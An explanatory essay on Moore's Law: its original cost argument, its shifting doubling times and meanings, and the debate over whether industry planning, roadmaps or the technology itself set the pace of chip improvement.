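# Was Moore's Law a Plan, a Predictable Trend or a Maximum Pace of Progress?

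## What Moore's Law says and what is disputed about it

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a leading computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and changed it to two years in 1975. Leading chips have gone from a few dozen components in 1965 to billions today, and people disagree about why the growth was so regular. Some say that chipmakers made the trend happen by planning for it. Others think a forecaster could have predicted it from past data alone, and some think technology can't improve much faster than that.

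A component is an elementary part of an electronic circuit, such as a resistor, capacitor or diode. The most important component is the transistor, a switch that turns a current on or off. Around 1960, most engineers still wired components together by hand on a circuit board. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon with the components and their wiring formed together on it. Manufacturers make many chips side by side on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer up. Fairchild announced the first silicon chip built this way, with four transistors, in 1961, according to lithography specialist Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum.

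These early chips cost more than the same circuits built by hand, and hardly anyone bought them except NASA and the US military. When the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the business, he wanted to show that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

### Why the argument was about cost

The core of the case that Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put forward is a cost curve with a lowest point. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it has five components or ten, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. This cannot go on indefinitely, because silicon has defects, and a chip with more components has more places where a defect can ruin it. The share of chips that work, called the yield, goes down. If a chip costs C to make, has n components, and works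 with probability Y(n), then each component on a working chip costs

C / (n × Y(n)).

As an invented example, suppose that a chip costs $10. With 10 components and a yield of 90%, each working component costs $1.11. With 50 components and a yield of 60%, the cost falls to 33 cents. With 100 components and a yield of 20%, it rises back to 50 cents. The best number to aim for is somewhere near 50, even though the factory can make chips with 100.

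Moore put the real minimum cost per component for 1965 at 50 components per chip. Tuomi notes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore's curve for 1962 had its minimum at about 10. As manufacturers learned to make chips with fewer defects, the minimum moved to larger numbers of components and costs fell along the whole curve. Moore expected the minimum to reach about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

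Sceptics argued that yields would collapse long before that, but they mistakenly treated transistor failures as independent. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20% of the transistors factories made at the time worked. If each transistor independently had a 20% chance of working, the chance that all eight on a chip worked would be 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 400,000. But a defect takes up space, as Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum, so two transistors that sit close together will often both work or both fail. Putting eight of them on one chip therefore reduced the yield much less than this calculation implies.

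For the forecast itself, Moore plotted the number of components on Fairchild's chips against the year. He had five points. The earliest was a single transistor from 1959, and the latest was a chip with about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of one doubling a year. He extended the line for ten years. Starting from 64 components in 1965, ten doublings give

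64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536,

which Moore gave as 65,000 components in 1975. He also checked that so many would fit. Existing methods could place 500 components along an inch, hence 250,000 in a square inch, so that 65,000 needed only about a quarter of a square inch. No new science was necessary, in his view, only engineering.

Tuomi points out that Moore ran together two arguments, which most retellings leave out. One used the cost curves, and the other used actual chips, which Moore treated as if they were the cheapest possible. The two give slightly different rates. The cost curves go from 10 components in 1962 to 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months, and then to 1,000 by 1970, a doubling every 14 months. The one-year figure comes from the line through the five chips, all from one company. That was little evidence for a thousandfold extrapolation, though the result for 1975 was only about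 a factor of two too high.

### One year, two years and eighteen months

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the trend down into its causes. Sixteen years of annual doubling since 1959 amount to a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which let engineers fit more into the same area. Together these make 640, so a factor of about 100 remained. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly removing wasted space between components.

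Moore thought cleverness could add little more. Intel was working on a type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, in which the components already sat about as close together as they could, and he saw room for at most another factor of four. Further growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines. Together these had produced a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded, taking cleverness to be half of all progress, and so arrived at a doubling every two years. He expected the slower pace to begin by the end of the decade.

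In a speech to chip engineers, *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) credited the best-known version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to his Intel colleague David House. House was talking about processor performance, which he reckoned rose somewhat faster than the number of components. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates his figure to around 1975. By the 1980s, according to Tuomi, people were using the 18-month figure for the number of transistors instead and calling that Moore's Law.

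Some writers give doubling times and others give yearly growth, so it helps to be able to convert. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows each year by

2^(1/T) − 1.

For T = 2 this is √2 − 1, or 41%, rather than 50%, because the second year's growth builds on the first's.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on a chip | 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
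| House | Processor performance | 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on a chip | 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |

After a decade, doubling every year gives 32 times as many components as doubling every two years, so anyone who says that Moore's Law "held" needs to specify which version they mean.

### Five quantities that go by the same name

They also have to say what was doubling, because the number of transistors on a chip is different from their density. Fortune (2024) described Moore's Law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip and added that this was "basically transistor density". The number is the density multiplied by the chip's area, and in Moore's own breakdown for 1959 to 1975, the area grew 20-fold, the density about 3,200-fold and the number of components about 64,000-fold.

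Speed is even further removed from what Moore's Law describes. For several decades a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power, a rule named for the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Speed and transistor count rose together, so confusing them did little harm. The rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below 100 nanometres and began to leak too much current when switched off. Chipmakers kept adding transistors, but individual transistors were no longer getting faster as they had before, so many of the extra ones were used to put several processors on one chip, as Mack describes in IEEE Spectrum.

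Moore divided the industry's revenue by the number of transistors it shipped and found that the average price of a transistor had dropped from about a dollar to 0.2 millionths of a dollar over some 35 years. That is a five-million-fold reduction, or a halving about every 19 months. It depended on the price of finished silicon, which stayed at roughly a billion dollars an acre for decades, so each increase in density lowered the cost per transistor. By 2015 the price of silicon was no longer steady. Mack estimated in IEEE Spectrum that the cost of a given area of silicon had been rising by about 10% a year for a decade, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Transistors were therefore getting cheaper by about 17.5% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), instead of the 25% a steady silicon price would have given.

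The last measure is price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Most computer users care about this measure, and by the 1990s many people used "Moore's Law" to mean this. Price-performance depends on the number, speed and cost of transistors and on how well engineers design the chip, so it can keep rising after growth in the transistor count slows. Fortune reported in 2024 that the number of transistors on a chip was no longer doubling every two years, but that chipmakers were getting more value from chips by designing them for particular jobs such as AI.

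Strictly, Moore's Law is only about the number of components on a chip, and even that meaning has shifted. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975, as Tuomi observes, he was plotting the most complex chips, which need not be the cheapest per component. Intel's *Press Kit* still includes cost, saying that transistors double every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The economist Kenneth Flamm remarks that the phrase became shorthand for innovation in chip manufacturing generally, and Moore himself observed that people used it for almost any exponential change in technology. This loose usage matters for the disputes below, because a study of price-performance and a study of transistor counts can reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Here Moore's Law means the regular doubling of the number of components on a leading chip.

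### Cause, prediction and maximum

One dispute is about whether planning produced the trend. Mack argues in IEEE Spectrum that Moore's observation became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tuomi denies that Moore's Law ever drove the industry and attributes the rapid progress to the unusual economic conditions in which chipmakers operated. Moore's own account is somewhere in between. Moore wrote that nobody analysed the pace at first, but companies came to notice a pattern and deliberately tried to continue it, eventually through a roadmap, a shared schedule of technical targets. Settling the dispute would require knowing how fast the number of components would have grown if nobody had heard of Moore's Law.

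A separate question is whether someone who had only the data up to a certain year could have forecast the later numbers, and how large an error they should have expected. One famous success is not enough to answer this, because many people were making forecasts and the good ones are easier to remember. Moore recalls a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives where Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would be making 750 million logic gates (small circuits that perform one logical operation) a year in about a decade, and Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer. Moore thought Haggerty's prediction very perceptive and Knowles's ridiculous, but Knowles turned out to be right and Haggerty's number was far too low. If Moore could not tell in advance which of his colleagues to believe, the accuracy of his own trend line might be partly luck.

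The last dispute is about whether the pace was a maximum. This can mean either that chips could not have improved any faster, however much money and effort companies had put in, or that no technology improves faster than chips did. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because some other technology might have improved faster than chips could.

Settling one of these disputes does not settle the others. For example, if every company keeps to a published schedule, the trend is both planned and easy to predict, because forecasters can read the schedule. But companies can also miss their schedules. Chipmakers intended to print with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, and in 2015 they were still waiting for it. A trend can also be regular without a plan, when many firms each make small improvements and the irregularities average out. Moore's points for 1959 to 1965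 lay near a straight line before there was a Moore's Law for anyone to follow.

The absence of a plan also does not imply that progress went as fast as it could. Competing companies will stop improving a product when the next improvement is no longer profitable. In his 1965 article, for example, Moore wrote that packaging a chip cost so much more than the silicon inside it that manufacturers had no incentive to raise their yields, although they could have done so. A planned pace may be slower than the maximum too, if the schedule is comfortable. Or the planners may simply write down the fastest pace that their engineers consider feasible, in which case the plan will match the trend perfectly without having caused it.

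The same piece of history can still be evidence on more than one of these points. For a long time, the industry introduced a new process generation, meaning a manufacturing process that makes smaller features on the chip, about every three years. According to Moore, once companies recognised this rhythm, they moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. If he is right about the reason, awareness of the trend changed its pace, and one generation every three years had never been the maximum. If better tools happened to become available at the same time, the change is not evidence of planning, and the maximum pace itself may have increased.

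## The view that the industry made Moore's Law come true

On this view, the number of components on a chip kept doubling because chipmakers expected it to and invested accordingly. That would make Moore's Law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Mollick (2006), who doubts this view, describes a loop in which companies use the law to predict how far chips will have advanced in a few years, adopt the prediction as a production goal, and then count reaching the goal as confirmation of the law. The Computer History Museum's *1965* applies the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to Moore's revised forecast of 1975, a doubling every two years.

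### What Moore and Mead said

Moore himself described the law as self-fulfilling. Interviewing him for Scientific American in September 1997, Gibbs, in *Gordon E. Moore*, suggested that the smooth line on the usual graph hid a lot of difficult engineering. Moore agreed and said that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. In a March 2005 interview, partly reprinted in Malik's *Moore on Moore's Law* (2023), Moore said that the forecast first turned out more accurate than he had ever imagined, then became self-fulfilling once the industry recognised that it had to keep up that rate or fall behind. For the fiftieth anniversary in 2015, he said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore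 (1929-2023) saw the future*).

The pressure to keep up came from costs. At a public event in September 2005, which Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore explained that each process generation makes things cheaper than the last, so a company one generation behind has both higher costs and a slower product. But a company can't get very far ahead either. In the interview that Malik reprinted, Moore said that a company that wants the next generation long before anyone else has to bear the cost of the equipment by itself. Companies that lose money by either lagging or leading will stay close together. This may help explain both why the trend was fast and why it was so regular.

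*Moore's law was a socially constructed project*, a post on Derek Jones's blog Shape of Code, reproduces estimates that show how strong this incentive was and when it weakened. They give the price a contract manufacturer would charge for a chip with a fixed number of transistors. The chip costs $2,433 with the 2004 process and $713 with the 2009 process. The price fell even though a finished wafer had become more expensive, because many more chips fit on each wafer. The chip costs $233 with one process from 2018 and $238 with the 2020 process, so on cost alone a company no longer lost anything by staying one generation behind.

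Moore was more cautious when someone in the audience in 2005 asked how far the industry would have followed the trend on its own. He answered that he hadn't meant to set the industry a challenge. He had wanted to persuade customers that chips would become cheap, and "a lot of these things would have happened anyhow". He was sure that somebody else would have plotted the curves if he hadn't, and he didn't know whether the industry would be very different. His answer is compatible with a self-fulfilling prophecy, since somebody else's curve could have become a target just as easily. But Moore also spoke of a natural rate at which technology changes, and such a rate wouldn't depend on anyone predicting it.

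Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who popularised the phrase "Moore's Law", told Courtland in *Q&A: Carver Mead*, an interview for the law's fiftieth anniversary, that it is a law about "the way that humans are" and not a law of physics. He said that chips improve only if many clever people put in an enormous creative effort, and that they won't do so unless they believe it will succeed. He had made the same point at the 2005 event, where he said that people without that belief don't put in the extra hours needed to solve problems in the manufacturing process, so the yield doesn't improve.

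Mead also gave people a reason for the belief. Moore had shown him the plot long before publishing it, and one day asked him whether electron tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons leak through thin insulating layers, would limit how small a transistor could be. Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen worked out that transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres, about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible. Mead first presented the work in 1968, and a paper with the numbers followed in 1972. He recalled that after that, people began to take seriously the idea that the limit was far off.

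The writer Kevin Kelly objects that the materials determined the pace, whatever people believed. Even if he is wrong, Mead's argument plausibly explains only why engineers worked on smaller transistors at all, since nobody would have if everyone had thought them impossible. It doesn't explain the pace, because an engineer who expects a doubling every three years has as much reason to work hard as one who expects it every two. Belief could set the pace only if people also expected each advance by a particular date.

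### Moore's Law inside Fairchild and Intel

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (*Enterprise & Society*, 2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer makes the main case that a chipmaker used the law to steer its work. His sources include Moore's papers at Stanford and interviews with David House and other Intel managers. Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive improvements in chips and manufacturing, sell Fairchild's and Intel's products, and beat other companies.

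If Lécuyer is right, the law was a way of steering Fairchild's work as well as a forecast in a magazine. This wouldn't contradict what Moore said in 2005, because a goal for one company is not a challenge to a whole industry. But it would mean that Fairchild's later chips are not fully independent evidence for the forecast, because Moore also ran the company's research.

A chipmaker needs a forecast of this kind because a complicated chip takes years to design, and by the time it is ready the factory will have moved on to a better process. A chip designed for today's process will be out of date when it appears, but if the designers plan for too many transistors, the factory won't be able to make the chip at a reasonable yield. Suppose a factory can now put 1 million transistors on a chip and the new design is due in four years. If that number doubles every two years, the designers should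 plan for 4 million.

A forecast can also help sell chips. A customer who builds a computer around one company's processor will probably want that company's next processor too, so it helps if the company can describe that processor in advance. House recalled at the 2005 event that the transistor count did little to help sell processors. Intel's marketing therefore quoted the 18-month doubling in performance, especially when competing against rival designs.

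Intel could not keep to the curve alone, because it depended on other companies to develop the materials and machines. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily among engineers and suppliers, and later established the industry's roadmaps. He thinks their skill in managing the roadmaps helped Intel, the company that did most to spread the schedule, to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

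This is good evidence that Intel pursued Moore's Law on purpose, but weaker evidence that its chips improved faster as a result. If the factory would have reached 4 million transistors anyway, the forecast helped the designers know what to expect but didn't speed up progress. To show that the target made a difference, one would need cases where engineers were heading for a lower number and the company spent more money or changed its methods to reach the target.

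### Why a shared schedule helps

Chipmakers print a pattern onto a wafer by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and then through a lens onto a light-sensitive chemical. To print smaller features, a manufacturer needs a better lens, a chemical that suits it and masks with finer patterns. It also needs instruments that can find smaller defects and software that lets designers handle more transistors. Different companies supply these things, and each needs years to develop its part, but the lens and the chemical are useless without each other.

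Suppose, as an invented example, that a new process needs five suppliers. Each has to spend $100 million in advance, and gets back $200 million if all five are ready on time and nothing otherwise. If a supplier thinks that each of the others will be ready with probability p, and that their chances are independent, its expected return is

$200 million × p⁴.

With p = 0.8, the return is about $82 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody invests, even though every supplier thinks each of the others will probably be ready. With p = 0.95, the return is about $163 million, so everyone invests. The break-even point is about 0.84, and expectations on either side of it are self-fulfilling. If a published schedule that the suppliers trust raises p from 0.8 to 0.95, they all invest, and the new process gets built because they expected it to be.

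This calculation would work as well with three years as with two, or with any other interval long enough for the engineers to do the job. The argument therefore supports the planning view in one respect, because it shows how a shared expectation could have led the industry to one of several feasible paces. It also shows a limit to planning, because if one of the five cannot solve its technical problem, the other four lose their money however confident they were.

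The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, explains why coordination became more important over time. Fairchild and Intel did little basic research. They kept their researchers close to the factory floor so that results became products within months, and Intel at first left long-range work to companies like IBM and RCA. Other chipmakers copied this successful model and left long-range research to equipment makers, universities, research consortia and governments. A new process eventually depended on many organisations that could not see what the others were doing, so they needed a common target. If Mody is right, a schedule would have mattered much less in 1970, when a large company could do more of the work itself, than in 1995.

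### The roadmaps

American chipmakers began to write such a schedule together when they were losing to Japan. Japanese companies had cooperated on chip research since 1975, and in the mid-1980s Japan overtook the United States in market share. Kyu traces the American response in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, using the roadmaps' own documents. In 1982 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of the US chipmakers, set up a corporation to fund university research. SEMATECH, a consortium to improve American manufacturing equipment, followed in 1987. The association sponsored the first roadmap in 1992 and published fuller national editions in 1994 and 1997. In April 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

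The foreword to the 1994 edition explained that chips were becoming complex so quickly that the US industry was in danger of falling below its historical rate of progress unless companies shared a vision and cooperated more in early research. People who knew the industry well therefore thought the trend would not continue without a plan. But they were also arguing for cooperation and research money, and the trend had already lasted more than 25 years without a roadmap.

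Eight working groups of experts wrote the 1994 edition, each responsible for an area such as printing, wiring, packaging or design. One table listed the top-level targets for the next 15 years, and each group worked out what its area would have to deliver. The targets for DRAM, the type of chip computers use as main memory, set the pace for most of the others.

| Year of first shipment | Smallest feature (micrometres) | Bits per DRAM chip | Cost per bit (thousandths of a cent) |
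|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 0.017 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 0.007 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 0.003 |
| 2004 | 0.13 | 4 billion | 0.001 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 0.0005 |
| 2010 | 0.07 | 64 billion | 0.0002 |

Quadrupling every three years means doubling every 18 months, a rate between Moore's rates of 1965 and 1975. Smaller features account for only one of the two doublings in each step. Going from 0.35 to 0.25 micrometres shrinks a memory cell to (0.25 / 0.35)² = 0.51 of its original area, so about twice as many fit in the same space. The other doubling had to come from larger chips and tighter layouts.

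These dates were not binding, and chipmakers did not wait for them. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that the industry drew up road maps to stay exactly on the curve, and that each company then tried to get ahead of it. Leading processors reached 0.13 micrometres in 2001, three years before the date in the table.

Dennard's rule let engineers fill in a table so far ahead, because it gives the voltage, current and power of a transistor once its dimensions are known. They assumed a pace of shrinking, calculated what it would require, and compared the requirements with what existing methods could do. They then coloured each target white if factories already had a solution and were improving it, yellow if engineers knew a solution, and red if nobody knew one. People in the industry called the red boxes the "redbrick wall".

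Who should work on a target also depended on how far away it was. For the next two process generations, the requirements were mostly clear and companies were to pay for their own development. Industry, universities and governments were to share the research for the third and fourth. Beyond that, where many boxes were red, the plan relied mainly on universities, government laboratories and consortia. This was supposed to save money because companies would not duplicate each other's work, and researchers would test the doubtful part of an idea before anyone paid to commercialise all of it.

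The process also identified work that nobody was responsible for. The groups preparing the 1992 roadmap noticed that contamination control, measurement and computer modelling mattered to several areas, but that companies had no department in charge of them. The 1994 edition reported that these technologies either had no management direction or budget, or had someone in charge who had no duty to coordinate. The working groups then had to state what they needed from these fields, most of which eventually got working groups of their own. A company planning alone would probably not have found all of these gaps, so their discovery is some of the clearest evidence that the roadmap did more than describe an existing trend.

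Kyu follows one target through successive editions. The 2001 edition set a target of 0.0041 square micrometres for the area of a single DRAM cell by 2013, in a red box because no solution was known. The next three editions relaxed the 2013 target to 0.0061. By 2007 researchers had a solution, a radical change to the structure of the transistor, and the 2009 and 2011 editions tightened the target to 0.0038 and then 0.0031. This proved too ambitious, and the 2013 edition gave 0.0047, about 15% above the 2001 target.

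Kyu credits the planners' warning in 2001 that shrinking alone would fail by 2013. It led researchers to start looking for alternatives early, and they finished barely in time. This is good evidence that the roadmap directed research towards the right problem. The evidence that it set the pace is weaker, because the planners raised and lowered the target as the engineering went well or badly. A schedule that people revise every two years to match what they think is feasible will always be fairly close to what happens.

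The roadmaps did not say how anyone should carry out the research or which programmes would pay for it, partly because the planners did not want to favour one solution over another. They also did not consider how markets would behave. Kyu compares them to the advice of expert consultants, but still concludes that they kept the trend going for almost 25 years. However, the study does not compare the industry with one that lacked a roadmap, and Kyu describes it as an initial study.

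The last international edition was the 2015 one, and by 2016 the series had ended. A successor with a different agenda, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, completed its first report in 2017. At that point the nearest red box for the DRAM cell was only four years away, compared with twelve in 2001. There were also fewer companies to coordinate. The cost of a chip factory had doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, and only the largest companies could still afford to keep up.

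### Moore's Law as an institution and as a project

Mody calls Moore's Law a human construct, and roadmaps are only the most formal version of what he means. He starts from another historian, David Brock, who compares Moore's Law to an act of Congress. The industry's leading organisations in effect passed it, and they keep it in force because it helps them coordinate. Mody adds that hardly anyone experiences it this way. Even the head of a chip company feels bound by the law, because he believes his competitors and suppliers are bound by it. The suppliers in the invented example are in the same position, because once each expects the other four to be ready, it would be foolish not to be ready too.

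Mody therefore likens Moore's Law to the law of supply and demand, which describes how people behave collectively but which no individual can change. He borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase about economics, "an engine, not a camera", meaning that the theory helps to produce the behaviour it describes. Mody accepts that materials limit how quickly engineers can learn to make things smaller.

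One of his arguments is not very strong. He points out that if the world economy collapsed or nobody bought processors, companies would have neither the money nor the incentive to continue. That is true, but it is also true of cars and aeroplanes. It shows that progress needs people and money, but not that a different agreed rate would have produced a different pace.

Jones includes much more than the roadmaps in what he calls a socially constructed project, such as the software used to design chips. Early engineers drew chips by hand, down to the individual transistor, so a chip with twice as many transistors needed about twice as many engineers. Moore had worried about this, and Mead remembered him showing a plot in which the design effort rose exponentially. Jones estimates that without design software the transistor count would have stalled in the early 1980s at around 150,000. Intel's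 80386 processor of 1985 already had 275,000, according to Kyu.

Customers also had to want the extra transistors. Jones gives much of the credit to the personal computer, which IBM introduced in 1981 with an Intel processor. New software needed more memory or a newer processor, so people replaced machines that still worked, and their money paid for the next factory. He does not claim to know how much each factor mattered, and he ends by asking, without answering, whether the doubling would have slowed earlier if Intel and Microsoft had not dominated the market, or if software had quickly become good enough.

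Jones may well be right that all of this was necessary, but "project" suggests more foresight than there was. Moore recalled in 2005 that Intel had aimed to get its new processor into about 2,000 products and got it into nearly 3,000. One was a machine at IBM whose purpose Intel didn't quite know, and it turned out to be the personal computer. Intel therefore found the market that paid for much of the later growth largely by luck.

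### How far the planning reached

The first roadmap dates from 1992, so it cannot have coordinated the industry during the law's first 25 years. Lécuyer's evidence of deliberate planning in that period concerns Fairchild and Intel, and their competitors may not have planned in the same way.

A defender of the planning view can reply that a company could follow the law without knowing about it. If Intel planned for twice as many transistors every two years and succeeded, its competitors had to match it or lose customers. This argument would work if Intel had been ahead everywhere, but in the mid-1980s the American industry as a whole was losing its lead to Japan, so Japanese companies probably set the pace for many chips.

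Moore's recollection suggests that Japanese companies planned by a simple rule about memory chips. He told Gibbs that the industry had once seemed to move in more or less random directions, which did not suit their top-down way of working. Then they noticed that each generation of DRAM chips held four times as much data as the last. Moore said they "could multiply by four as well as any of us", and from then on they knew where the industry was going and became formidable competitors. He joked that this was the best thing he ever did for them, but anyone could have seen the pattern in the chips on the market.

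The Japanese case supports the broad planning view that companies invest more confidently when they share an expectation about the next generation. It gives weaker support to the narrower claim that this expectation was Moore's Law. If the Japanese companies expected a new generation with four times as many components every three years, the interval in the later American roadmaps, their rule amounts to a doubling every 18 months. After ten years, that gives about three times as many components as a doubling every two years. Each rule may have guided its own kind of chip, but the industry as a whole can't have been following both.

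## The view that the trend arose without a plan

A trend can be regular even if nobody tries to keep it regular. In his 2009 Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly argues that this is largely true of chips. He accepts that roadmaps focused money and effort on keeping up with Moore's Law. But he thinks expectations alone can't explain such steady progress, and that the technology itself explains most of it.

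### Kelly's argument

Kelly's first premise is that exponential trends often begin before anyone notices them. The amount of data that fits on a magnetic disk began to grow exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about fifty years before the disk industry had a named law of its own. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing that the cost of reading DNA was falling exponentially, reviewers said they knew of no evidence for the trend, so experts' belief in it could hardly have been causing it.

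Kelly also reports that IBM set the pace of disk improvement until about 1990, at a rate that kept its profits comfortable. This weakens the disk example, because IBM had a plan, even though the plan had no well-known name. The DNA example is better, but it shows only that the reviewers were unaware of the trend. The companies that built the sequencing machines may have had their own targets.

His second premise is that belief doesn't produce the same progress in other technologies. His main examples are solar panels and batteries, which are examined more closely below.

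The third premise is that technologies with the same investors and the same kind of engineers improve at different rates. In Kelly's examples, the doubling time for performance ranged from 8 to 30 months, with 21 months for processors and 16 months for memory chips. At those rates, processors become 52 times better in ten years and memory chips 181 times better, and the ratio between them doubles about every 5.6 years. Kelly thinks that such a gap within one industry must come from the technologies themselves.

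Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, gave Kelly a more ordinary explanation for why so many doubling times are close to two years. He said a company needs a year or two to design, test and sell an improvement, and almost any engineer can make something twice as good, but making it five or ten times as good is very hard. Kelly replies that engineers in other fields work the same way without producing exponential trends. This is a reasonable reply, but different rates don't rule out planning, because makers of memory chips and of processors can each follow their own rule, as the Japanese memory makers did.

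Kelly concludes that the direction of progress is inevitable but its speed is not. He argues that any civilisation that discovers microelectronics will notice that smaller circuits are faster and cheaper, and will achieve at least 25 doublings, the number he had counted on Earth. How long each doubling takes will depend on the economy, for example on whether it has ten thousand engineers or ten million. He thinks that if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, its chips would also have improved exponentially, though perhaps more slowly. He also argues that nobody could end the trend by announcing that it was over, because one company that carried on would restart the competition.

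These thought experiments illustrate the conclusion but aren't evidence for it. The conclusion is also much weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the number of components by 33 million. Doubling every decade, which Kelly explicitly allows, would multiply it by 32. Someone could agree with everything Kelly says about direction and still believe that planning made the difference between those two outcomes.

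### Solar panels and batteries

Kelly wrote that solar panels and batteries had been improving for two decades, but not exponentially. He argued that if belief were enough to create a trend, solar cells would have halved in cost every two years, because investors would have loved that. People usually replied that solar cells and batteries depend on chemistry. Kelly rejected this because making chips is chemistry too, as Mead says.

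The premise looks wrong today. A solar panel cost roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and well under $1 by 2020. A hundredfold fall over 45 years averages about 10% a year. Battery packs for electric cars cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and less than $150 in 2023, an average fall of about 14% a year. A cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year is falling exponentially, however small the percentage. Kelly seems to have treated "exponential" as if it meant "as fast as chips". For batteries he also looked at density, which can rise slowly while the price drops quickly. By 2023 Bits&Chips was listing solar cells and batteries as technologies that resemble chips in this respect.

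Kelly therefore can't use his two examples of technologies that failed to improve exponentially although everyone wanted them to. Comparing transistors with solar panels would make a better argument. Both industries work with silicon, but the cost of a transistor fell by about 35% a year for decades, over three times as fast as the cost of a solar panel. This would count against the planning view only if solar companies expected to halve their costs every two years as firmly as chipmakers did, and Kelly gives no evidence that they ever did.

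### Computation per dollar since 1900

If computing improved exponentially long before there were chips, chipmakers' plans can't be the whole explanation. Kelly relies here on *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), which plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers. The machines use five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

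On a graph where an exponential trend would be a straight line, Kurzweil's points bend upwards. Computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fits the data with

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where C is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 0.00001 in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. It implies that computation per dollar had already grown about 6,000-fold by 1940.

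The economist William Nordhaus found almost no such growth before the war. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the prices and speeds of 253 devices with a person doing arithmetic by hand. He estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. The trend then broke sharply, most likely in 1944, though he could not determine the exact year from the data.

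Nordhaus reports the fall in cost as a logarithmic rate r, from which the ordinary yearly fall is 1 − e^(−r) and the time to halve is (ln 2)/r. For 1945 to 1955, r is 0.451, so the cost fell by 36% a year and halved every 18 months. Converting his other rates in the same way gives:

| Period | Fall in the cost of computation per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
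| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 46% | 14 months |

The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Nordhaus compares typical machines from each period instead, he gets growth of around 3% a year, about the same as the economy as a whole. He also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a champion abacus user won four of five events against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan.

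The early data are poor. Nordhaus had figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) put the gain in speed between 1900 and 1940 much higher than Nordhaus did, at a thousandfold over manual methods. Errors of a factor of three at both ends would raise Nordhaus's tenfold gain to ninetyfold, still far below Moravec's estimate.

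The choice of end point probably matters more. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine from 1900 to 1939 is 18 times as fast as a person, and the typical machine from the 1940s, when relays and vacuum tubes came into use, is 1,670 times as fast. A line from 1900 to one of these early relay or vacuum tube machines will be steep even if speeds barely rose for most of the period. Nordhaus, Moravec and Kurzweil also share some of their data, so their agreement about the years after 1945 does not amount to three independent confirmations. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that much of the data Nordhaus used in an earlier version came from Moravec, and Kurzweil's source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, also includes Moravec's figures.

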